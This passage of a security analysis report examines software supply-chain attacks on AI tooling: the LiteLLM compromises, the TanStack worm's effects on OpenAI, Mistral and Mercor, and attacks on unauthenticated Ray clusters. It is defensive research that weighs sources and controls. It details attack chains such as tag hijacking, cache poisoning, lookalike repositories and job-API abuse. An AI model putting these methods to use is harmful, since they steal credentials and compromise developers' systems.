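None of the download figures counts installations of the malicious versions. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads by applying the project's average of 287 an hour to roughly half an hour, though it also describes the malware as reaching "hundreds of thousands of developers". The same method gives about 187 downloads over the full 39 minutes. Both estimates are rough guesses because the average includes downloads of older versions.

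Lock files record the exact version of every dependency. A lock file from the previous week would have kept a project on the clean version 1.26.0 of agent-framework, provided nobody updated the file during those 39 minutes, so IT-Administrator goes too far in claiming that lock files would not have protected users. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked all the versions in the table.

A malicious version can also stay in use after PyPI quarantines it. If the team in the example had built its image during the 31 minutes the version was available, the image would still have contained agent-framework after the quarantine. The malicious code would have run in Tuesday's training job and every later job until somebody rebuilt the image.

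## How was LiteLLM compromised twice in 2026?

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs one interface to language models from many companies. Developers can use it as a library inside an application, and organisations can run it as a gateway, a server that handles everyone's requests. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it in March and again in October 2026. The March attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token through a compromised security scanner. The October attacker started with a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May.

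### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

LiteLLM supports about 140 AI providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. Each provider issues its customers an API key, which shows who is making a request and who should pay for it. A company that runs LiteLLM usually stores all these keys in it, so that staff don't need their own and the company can track its spending. The security firm Check Point Research told TechRadar that such keys give "direct, billable access to AI providers" without any further login.

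LiteLLM is not training code, but many teams that train models also use other developers' models to write training examples or grade answers, and a gateway like LiteLLM is a convenient way to reach those models. Some teams get LiteLLM only as an indirect dependency of another package. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) lists MLflow, an experiment tracker, among the packages that can install it this way. A malicious version on a training team's machine could steal the credentials for a data store or a cluster.

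### March: from a security scanner to a PyPI token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's program for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar (2026), someone exploited a `pull_request_target` flaw in Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February, much like the Ultralytics attacker, and obtained a powerful access token. Aqua replaced the exposed credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access. An intruder who still has one working credential during a gradual replacement may be able to use it to read the new ones.

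On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to add malicious code to the scanner. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group used an automated account called aqua-bot to change 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, the packaged form of the scanner that GitHub workflows run. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it to another. Projects that specified an old, trusted version by its tag therefore received the malicious code. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* explains that this code copied secrets from the build machines that ran it.

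LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a specific version, and the poisoned scanner stole the system's token for publishing to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) both name Trivy as the source, so this link is well established, but the exact route is less clear. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) attributes the theft to the poisoned GitHub Action, while Boost Security points to LiteLLM's jobs on CircleCI, a different build service. A CircleCI job would have needed an infected copy of the scanner program itself. That is possible, since SOCRadar reports that TeamPCP also got into the systems that release Trivy.

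The attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, 13 minutes later, 1.82.8. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) notes that LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean. Corgea (2026) found that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran on import, while 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran it whenever Python started. PyPI describes the malware as running on installation, which isn't quite right for either version, although the code in 1.82.8 would usually run soon afterwards, when Python next started.

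The start-up file also exposed the attack. The malware launched a new Python process, which read the start-up file and launched another, and the processes multiplied until they crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots filled it with comments. The attackers had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account. According to Boost Security, they also wiped 182 personal repositories and made public 70 private repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM.

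LiteLLM was one of several targets in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) lists the attacks in order: Trivy, packages on npm (the main JavaScript registry), Checkmarx's scanner KICS, LiteLLM, and, on 27 March, the communications company Telnyx's Python package. Akamai (2026) reports that credentials from one theft were used to carry out the next. It also reports that a ransomware group, Vect, announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which made any stolen password that a victim hadn't yet replaced more dangerous.

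### How long were the March versions available?

The first malicious version was uploaded at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM. PyPI published a security advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, at 16:15 UTC the same day. The discovery date of 25 March in CraftedSignal's *Malicious LiteLLM Versions Harvest Credentials* (2026) is therefore too late.

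Sources disagree about how long the versions were live. Dholakia and Jaff write that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. HackerNoon roughly agrees, putting the quarantine at about 11:25. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives 5.5 hours, but it counts until the deletion rather than the quarantine. Red Sky Alliance puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which would mean the versions were live for three hours.

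LiteLLM's official figure of 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package is probably too low. FutureSearch claims it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, and Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. If both are right, the quarantine took longer than 40 minutes unless PyPI acted before anyone reported the attack. Teams checking their logs would be safer searching the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00.

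### How many organisations did the March attack expose?

In August 2026 two security firms published estimates of the number of exposed organisations. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK put the number at close to 2,500.

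The archive is good evidence that the attackers stole data on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about any particular company on the list. A company's domain may appear in a stolen file because the company owned the machine or because a customer's settings mentioned one of its services. The latter seems a real possibility for AWS, whose addresses appear in many configuration files. One company can also own several domains, and some of the stolen keys may have expired or opened only a test system.

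Both firms may have worked from the same stolen files, so their similar totals are not necessarily independent confirmations. The archive may also include victims of other attacks in the campaign, since Akamai found that the LiteLLM versions carried the same credential-stealing code as the poisoned Trivy. Corgea warns against overinterpreting the August numbers. The only confirmed malicious packages are still versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

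For the campaign as a whole, the theft reaches level 3, confirmed intrusion. For most of the 2,488 domains, the only public information is that the domain is linked to something in the archive. Finding out whether anyone then used a stolen key to enter a company's systems requires checking that company's logs. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, is one company that has publicly linked a breach to LiteLLM.

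### October: from an unrevoked key to a signed release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes: a private repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, signed container images, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. These changes did not prevent the next attack, and LiteLLM (2026) admits that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

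LiteLLM's analysis of 23 October, quoted and summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), gives the best account of how this happened. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform was added to a public repository. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* defines the gateway's master key as the administrator's credential. The team noticed the mistake and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the Agent Platform master key.

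The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. LiteLLM had given the platform's agents an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation so that they could open pull requests. An account that could only propose changes would have been enough. The token gave the attacker access to every repository, and the attacker then ran build jobs that copied out the tokens of two more engineers.

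LiteLLM had also relaxed its release rules at the start of the week the malicious version came out. Normally the account tied to the office laptop had to approve each release. To get bug fixes to customers every day, LiteLLM temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for three engineers, which was enough to do both.

IT-Administrator reports that in the final steps, the attacker used the owner's token to replace the release workflow and switch off branch protection, a GitHub setting that stops people from overwriting a project's important code. The new workflow took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the genuine BerriAI/litellm with an extra hyphen. The source code in the genuine repository didn't contain the malware. A second engineer's account was used to approve the release, and a third was used to delete the workflow's logs.

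The security firm Socket found the lookalike repository's name in the container image's build records, according to Help Net Security. The records were accurate, so a program that compared that name with the genuine repository's would have caught the extra hyphen, but one that checked only whether LiteLLM had signed the image would have accepted it.

### LiteLLM's first explanation

On 21 October LiteLLM gave a different account of how the attacker got the tokens. It believed the attacker had entered an internal copy of its gateway, probably through a recently patched vulnerability, and found the tokens in the logs. LiteLLM said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway may then record. Two days later LiteLLM described parts of this account as "inaccurate or incomplete" and published the analysis that traces the attack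 to the master key. It left the old text online with a correction, but articles by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator still give the 21 October explanation.

LiteLLM's report about Claude Code may still be true, but the later account doesn't depend on it. The details about branch protection also come from the first explanation, but they fit the later one because the owner of a GitHub organisation can normally switch that protection off. Socket's finding supports the part about the lookalike repository.

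### What the October version reached

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images, including the one tagged "latest", were available until 14:20. The security firm Wiz said the malicious version was downloaded from PyPI about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA. LiteLLM normally has about 237,000 downloads in 104 minutes, based on Socket's figure of 23 million a week, so perhaps one download in five during that period was of the malicious version. Most of the others probably came from projects set to install a specific older version. The number of victims is probably well below 49,000 because many downloads come from automated builds.

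The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud and GitHub credentials, login files for AI coding tools, and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Socket cautions that this list shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attack worked against any particular gateway. Wiz, however, saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, to find out which AI models the credentials could reach. Criminals do this to run models at somebody else's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. For those victims the theft reaches level 3, but there is no public evidence that either LiteLLM attack changed anyone's training data or weights.

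### Which control would have stopped each attack?

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing Trivy to the hash of a clean copy | Would have stopped it | No effect |
| Trusted Publishing, with no stored PyPI token | Would probably have stopped it if the scanner ran in a separate job | Already in place |
| Revoking the exposed master key in May | No effect | Would have stopped it |
| Giving the agent platform a limited token | No effect | Would probably have stopped it |
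| Requiring approval from the office laptop | No effect | Might have stopped it |

Pinning the scanner, Trivy, to a hash would have been the strongest single control against the March compromise. Pinning it to a version tag would have given little protection, because the attackers had changed nearly all of Trivy's tags, whereas nobody can point a hash at different code. Trusted Publishing would have left no stored token to steal, but the scanner would still have needed to run in a separate job from the one that publishes. LiteLLM has since described a new pipeline with isolated environments, which is roughly this change.

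Revoking the master key would have been the best way to prevent the October compromise, and LiteLLM had more than four months to do it before anyone used the key. Giving the agents a limited token would have been a good second barrier, because a different leak could also have let someone into the platform. The laptop rule is harder to judge, because an attacker with the owner's token might also have been able to switch it off. The rule that replaced it required two accounts, which could both belong to one person.

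Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so an attacker can no longer steal one. This would not have helped in October, because the pipeline would sign whatever it built, so the attacker didn't need the key.

Both attacks depended on a failure to cancel access after a known exposure, at Aqua in March and at LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM couldn't make Aqua revoke its credentials properly, but it could limit what a scanner could reach. Users could have blocked all three malicious versions with a seven-day cooldown on PyPI packages. But pip's cooldown doesn't apply to container images, so a server that fetched the "latest" image between 11:46 and 14:20 on 21 October would have received the malware even with the cooldown.

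## What did package attacks reach inside AI companies?

Few victims of package attacks have publicly described what they lost, but OpenAI, Mistral and the training-data contractor Mercor are among those that have. An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, reached OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026. The March attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor. All three confirmed that malware had run on their machines or let an intruder in. Attackers claimed to have taken much more from Mistral and Mercor than either company has confirmed.

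### How the TanStack worm spread

On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. As in the Ultralytics break-in, the attacker first exploited a `pull_request_target` flaw and poisoned the build cache. According to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), during TanStack's release job, code from the cache then searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived credential that let the job publish to npm. The attacker therefore didn't need a long-lived publishing token.

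The TanStack attack, described as sophisticated in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), used techniques that were already public. The advisory lists Khan's 2024 article on cache poisoning as related research. According to the advisory, the attacker also copied the memory search from a March 2025 attack on another GitHub tool.

Anyone who installed an affected version ran a worm, a program that spreads on its own. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. It then found the npm packages the victim maintained and published new versions containing the worm.

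SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that defines security levels for software builds, reports that the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral and the software company UiPath. If a developer who maintains a small charting package installs an infected TanStack library, for example, the worm publishes a malicious release of the charting package under the developer's name. Other maintainers who install that release spread the worm to their own packages, so the original attacker doesn't need to know that the charting package exists.

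### What does a valid attestation prove?

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. The attacker used the release job's credential to get the attestations signed. They correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service, so nobody could have told them apart from the attestations on genuine releases.

Such an attestation proves that a particular build service produced a file while running a particular workflow from a particular repository. If PyTorch had published attestations for its dependencies, an installer that required one naming PyTorch's repository would have rejected the fake torchtriton, though an installer that required only a valid attestation might have accepted it. The TanStack packages would have passed even the stricter check.

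The attestation doesn't prove that the build ran only the code its developers intended. Several reports described the TanStack packages as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA disputes this. npm's attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and authenticate the record of it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. TanStack's release job had neither protection, because an earlier job could change its cache and code inside the build could read its credential.

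SLSA's argument that Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache is sound, though SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard. Isolation would not help if a maintainer approved malicious source code, because the build service would package that code and accurately record where it came from. SLSA also acknowledges that its standard does not cover unsafe workflow triggers.

Other checks could have caught this attack. Both release runs failed because TanStack's own tests found a problem, but the malware had already published the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for any package published by a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. Independently rebuilding the packages from the same source on separate machines would also have helped, because the rebuild would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache.

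### OpenAI

The malware reached two employee devices at OpenAI. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. It confirmed that the attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories and said that the incident affected no other information or code there.

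The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. An operating system uses such a certificate to check who made an app, so someone who stole one might be able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't specify whether the attackers had copied the certificates, but it began replacing them as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It left the old Mac certificate valid until then because revoking it sooner could have stopped people from installing the apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI also worked with platform providers to stop anyone from getting new Mac apps approved under the old certificate. It found no malware signed in its name.

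After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had started to roll out a minimum age for new package releases, similar to pip's cooldown. The two devices didn't have the new settings yet, and OpenAI wrote that the settings would have prevented the download. The rollout also included software to check the provenance of new packages, but this would probably have done little against TanStack's packages because their attestations were valid.

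The credential theft counts as level 3, confirmed intrusion. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had altered its software, and it separately checked its published software for unauthorised changes. The second assurance is stronger because it describes a specific check, but it covers only the programs OpenAI distributes to customers. The notice doesn't mention training code, training data or weights, and outsiders can't tell whether the affected repositories held any training code. OpenAI, which had hired an outside forensics firm, found no misuse of the stolen credentials, but it published these findings just two days after the attack.

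### Mistral

At Mistral, a French AI developer, the attack also produced malicious versions of the company's own SDKs (software development kits), which customers' programs use to call its models. The first appeared on npm within four hours of the first malicious TanStack release. Mistral (2026) lists nine malicious npm versions and one on PyPI, mistralai 2.4.6, and reports that an affected developer device was involved.

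The malicious code in the npm versions couldn't run because it referred to a missing file. The code in the PyPI version, 2.4.6, did run. When a Linux program imported the package, the code downloaded a credential stealer and ran it in the background. The downloaded file was named after Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, so it might not have looked out of place on a machine learning server. Version 2.4.6 was available for two to four hours. As with LiteLLM, teams that train models could have had the package on their machines.

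OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the package to TeamPCP, the group behind the March LiteLLM attack, and describes it as spreading to every package it could access. Mistral's advisory describes only credential theft for this version.

Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, having found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". By the final update, it had confirmed the affected device and the ten malicious releases. Attackers claimed to have about 450 of the company's repositories, which Mistral neither confirms nor denies in the advisory.

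The attackers' claim and Mistral's finding could both be true. Someone with a developer's GitHub token can copy every repository the developer can read, and doesn't need to touch a production server to do it. Mistral also doesn't define "global infrastructure". The number of repositories is a poor measure of the damage, because some may hold abandoned experiments and others important training code. The SDK tampering reaches level 3, but the repository claim remains unconfirmed.

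### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the start of April, it confirmed a security incident and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

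Mercor gave more detail in June in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts. It said the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. PyPI had removed the malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March, but this did not cut off access the attackers had already gained. The dates also seem hard to reconcile with Mercor's assurance that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity". In the letter, Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", perhaps confusing it with Trivy, the scanner through which attackers had compromised LiteLLM.

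Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of video recordings of interviews. The recordings make up nearly three quarters of the total, so the total is a poor measure of how much the attackers learned about training. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a smaller claim of "hundreds of gigabytes".

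Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the group had obtained the data, though researchers at the security firm Wiz thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the claim.

Mercor's clients mainly worried that the files might reveal how they train their models. Even without a model's weights, a competitor could learn from instructions to experts which skills a developer wants to improve and how it judges an answer. Meta's Chordus project, for example, taught models to check their answers against several web sources, according to Clubic. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the exposure of training methods as a fact, while Nolan more carefully attributes it to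 unconfirmed reports.

In its June statement, Mercor (2026) called the effect on customer information "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. That explanation does not cover the data of customers who don't. Mercor also said that sensitive information was affected for only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts, and that no employee data was affected.

TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor. According to Clubic, OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, Google assessed the incident, and Anthropic didn't comment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating. Contractors on the paused Meta projects could no longer log their hours. On 1 April, a class action began in a US federal court on behalf of more than 40,000 current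 and former contractors and clients.

Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta then ended its relationship with Mercor as part of a security review. Yet Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. Both accounts can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or was referring only to labs that were still its customers.

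### Did the attackers change any training material?

None of the three companies reported altered training code, training data or weights in these statements, and none explicitly ruled out such changes. This omission matters most for Mercor, which sells training data, because an intruder had access to some of its systems for up to a week. Mercor confirmed that the intruder downloaded data but didn't say whether they changed any. Altered expert answers could affect a client's model if the client trained on them, although work kept on clients' own platforms would have been harder for the intruder to reach.

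Grafana Labs, a software company outside the AI industry, reported more specific findings in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. It gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs, and Mandiant found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply its users. Mandiant also helped Mercor investigate, but Mercor's public statement contains no comparable finding about its training data.

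| Company | Confirmed | Claimed by attackers | Denied by the company | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Malware on two employee devices; theft of credentials from some internal repositories | No claim mentioned in OpenAI's notice | Theft of other code or information from those repositories; changes to published software | Which credentials the attackers took; whether the repositories held training code |
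| Mistral | One affected developer device; ten malicious SDK releases | About 450 repositories | Any impact on its "global infrastructure" | Whether the attackers copied repositories, and what those contained |
| Mercor | Intruder access between 24 and 30 March; downloads that included some experts' personal data | About 4 TB, including source code, a user database and interview recordings | Any effect on employee data; more than a "very limited" effect on customer information | How much data the intruder took; whether it revealed clients' training methods; whether the intruder changed any training data |

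## How were exposed Ray clusters exploited?

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work over many machines. Until late 2025 it had no built-in login, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run code on the cluster without hijacking a package or stealing a token. Criminals exploited this in two campaigns, mainly to mine cryptocurrency.

Ray runs Python code on many machines at once. For example, a team with a script that cleans one file of training text can add a few lines to it, and Ray will run it on every machine in a cluster to clean 10,000 files. Teams also use Ray to train models and serve them to users. One machine, the head node, distributes the work to the others. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025) describes using Ray to move a workload from a single machine to thousands. The PyTorch Foundation has hosted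 the project since October 2025, and the company Anyscale maintains it.

The head node also runs a dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing, and a Jobs API, through which other programs submit work. A job can be any system command, not just Python code. Ray is designed to run code that other people wrote, and Google Cloud warns its customers that anyone who can get a request to the head node can run whatever they like. Bishop Fox, a security firm that reported the missing login in 2023, found that an outsider could submit and delete jobs, get operating-system access to every machine in the cluster, and try to obtain the cluster's Amazon cloud credentials.

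### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

Bishop Fox and two other parties reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023, and Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login, which Anyscale denied was a flaw. OSV's entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. Anyone inside that boundary may already run any code, so a bug that lets them run code gives them nothing new. The company had considered adding a login but feared that it would provide only "the facade of security", and that users would rely on it and neglect their firewalls. This worry was reasonable because, according to Ray's security documentation, the framework relies heavily on a relative of pickle to pass Python objects around, so a password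 on the dashboard alone would have left other ways to send code to a cluster. The documentation also told users to restrict the dashboard to trusted parties. Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

The case against Anyscale is mostly about how people use Ray in practice. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, reports that many ready-made deployment templates opened the dashboard on all of a machine's network connections. Oligo also writes that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the reported flaw.

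Oligo's other complaint is that the "disputed" label hid the problem from the people who needed to know about it. It found that many vulnerability scanners ignored disputed entries. At the time, OSV's database didn't contain this one. A security team could therefore get a clean scan result while its cluster was open to the whole internet. Oligo calls this a "shadow vulnerability". The company sells a competing kind of tool, which watches programs as they run, but OSV did lack the entry.

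The gap has since narrowed. The security company Tenable published a network check, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), on 19 April 2024, a few weeks after Oligo's report. OSV now lists the flaw, and GitLab offers to detect it in a project's dependencies. But a scanner that only compares version numbers can misjudge the risk, because OSV lists just two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although other versions also lacked a login. Such a scanner could pass an exposed cluster running version 2.9 and flag a well-protected one running 2.8.0. To find out whether a cluster is in danger, someone has to test whether strangers can reach it.

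Anyscale released a tool to check whether a Ray cluster can be reached from the internet in March 2024, after Oligo showed it evidence of attacks on what Anyscale called "misconfigured" clusters. A script on the cluster has an outside server try to connect back to the cluster. Anyscale warned that the tool could miss an open port if the network forwarded traffic under a different port number. It could also raise a false alarm, because it doesn't check whether Ray is the program responding.

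Anyscale was right that the network should be the first barrier, since a cluster that strangers can't reach is much safer than one with a password and an open port. Its view that the network was a sufficient barrier was less convincing, because many Ray users were data scientists starting clusters from templates. Some platforms now build this protection in. Red Hat, for instance, automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster that customers create in version 3.0 of its AI platform.

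### The first campaign

Ray's dashboard keeps a history of submitted jobs, so Oligo could read the attackers' commands on compromised clusters and see which ones had worked. One type of job only looked up a domain name that the attackers controlled. The attackers learned from this DNS lookup that the cluster had run their code and what its address was. The torchtriton attacker used DNS lookups too, but to send out stolen files.

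Many clusters were already running cryptocurrency miners when Oligo found them. Oligo identified three kinds of miner and traced one attacker's account to a mining pool, a service through which miners combine computing power and share the income. The account ranked 148th out of 3,216. Attackers had also opened reverse shells, connections from the victim's machine back to their own that let them keep running commands.

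On the compromised machines, Oligo found passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found Hugging Face tokens that allowed their holder to replace existing models. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. The presence of these credentials doesn't prove that anyone took them. The clearest evidence of theft is in the job history, which showed that attackers had successfully printed the file of password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords for accounts on a machine) several times.

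The usual dates for this campaign, September 2023 to March 2024, rest partly on inference. The first miner that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo then found from public internet records that a related network address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. An open port shows that an attack was possible or being prepared by then, but not that anyone had broken into a Ray cluster. Oligo writes that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public, but elsewhere it treats September as the first evidence of an attack.

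The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Two days after the news broke, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 hosts worldwide with an exposed dashboard. The figures may differ because one dashboard can control many machines, and because some owners may have closed off their dashboards after reading the news. The estimate of hundreds of clusters therefore seems safer.

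Oligo also estimated that the affected machines might be worth almost a billion dollars, citing rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. The attackers earned far less, because mining brings in only a small part of what such machines cost to rent.

### The campaign that spread by itself

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers found a new group attacking Ray clusters through the same missing login. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, suggest that the operation may have begun in September 2024. The group, which called itself IronErn440, used each compromised cluster to find others. The cluster sent small test jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet, and any dashboard that ran one contacted the attackers, who then sent it the full malware.

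Inside a cluster, the attackers spread by using Ray as its developers intended. They asked the head node for a list of working machines and submitted a job to each one, so they didn't have to break into each machine. When a job failed, the attackers could read its error messages in Ray's logs and correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of that code, which is plausible but hard to prove. They base this on the code's long explanatory comments, which a human attacker would hardly bother to write.

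The attackers tried to stay hidden. Their program measured a cluster's resources and took about 60% of them, leaving the owner's work running. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, about 60% of the cluster was running at full load as a result. They gave the miner the name of an ordinary system service. They also kept its GPU use out of Ray's monitoring, so one dashboard showed 0% use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

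Other criminals were attacking the same clusters, and the groups competed for the processors. Some scripts killed rival miners and blocked their connections. One rule stopped any program that used more than a quarter of a processor, except the attackers' own miner. A training job would easily exceed that limit, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the competing groups often terminated legitimate work.

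Takedowns barely slowed the campaign. Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a page on GitLab, a site for hosting code. GitLab removed the page on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet: more than 200,000 and more than 230,000. Both come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and count servers that responded to a scan. Some later reports wrongly describe all of these servers as compromised. Some were honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" of the rest as vulnerable or compromised.

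The growth since 2024 is also unclear. A chart caption gives a tenfold increase, but the text compares the new total with "the few thousand" Oligo had seen earlier, which would make the increase at least twentyfold. Oligo didn't publish how many clusters IronErn440 had taken over.

### What could attackers have done to the models?

An attacker's job on a Ray cluster would usually run with the same permissions as the owner's training job, so it could copy the weights, replace a checkpoint, or change the training data before the next run. Oligo warned in 2024 that attackers could steal models or "infect models during the training phase", and this was technically possible on many of the clusters.

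In the second campaign, the researchers found proprietary model weights on some of the compromised machines. One server had access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work. (Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive would expand to petabytes, but that would require more than 4,000-fold compression, which is very unlikely for model weights.) Attackers could have taken any of this, but the only actual theft the researchers describe is of login details for MySQL databases. They don't report that anyone copied or changed a model.

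Both campaigns therefore reach level 3, confirmed intrusion, for the attackers' use of the machines and theft of some credentials. The evidence shows only that the attackers had enough access to steal models or tamper with them. No public finding reaches level 4, an effect on a model.

Some models on those clusters may still have been altered. The job history would show a command that opened a reverse shell, but probably not what the attacker typed into it afterwards, and one of these shells stayed open for 22 hours. Oligo also investigated from outside, without the victims' storage logs or copies of their original weights. It was unlikely to detect a changed checkpoint, so the lack of a finding is weak evidence that none were changed. The attackers' motives are somewhat more reassuring, because a miner earns money until someone notices it, and tampering with the owner's model would bring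 no extra income and might prompt an investigation.

### Tokens, and an attack through the browser

Anyscale added a login almost exactly two years after promising one. Three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described the lack of authentication as "a missing layer in Ray's security story". From version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, operators could require a shared token for every request to a cluster.

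Token authentication was initially off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated that default as a vulnerability and scored it 9.3. Anyscale has been changing the default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns tokens on for clusters that a Python script starts on the user's own machine. A cluster started from the command line without a token still runs without a login, but shows a warning. The documentation says the change will reach all clusters, including those with many machines, in version 2.61. According to Ray's guide to that version, the head node will refuse to start without a token unless the operator has deliberately disabled authentication.

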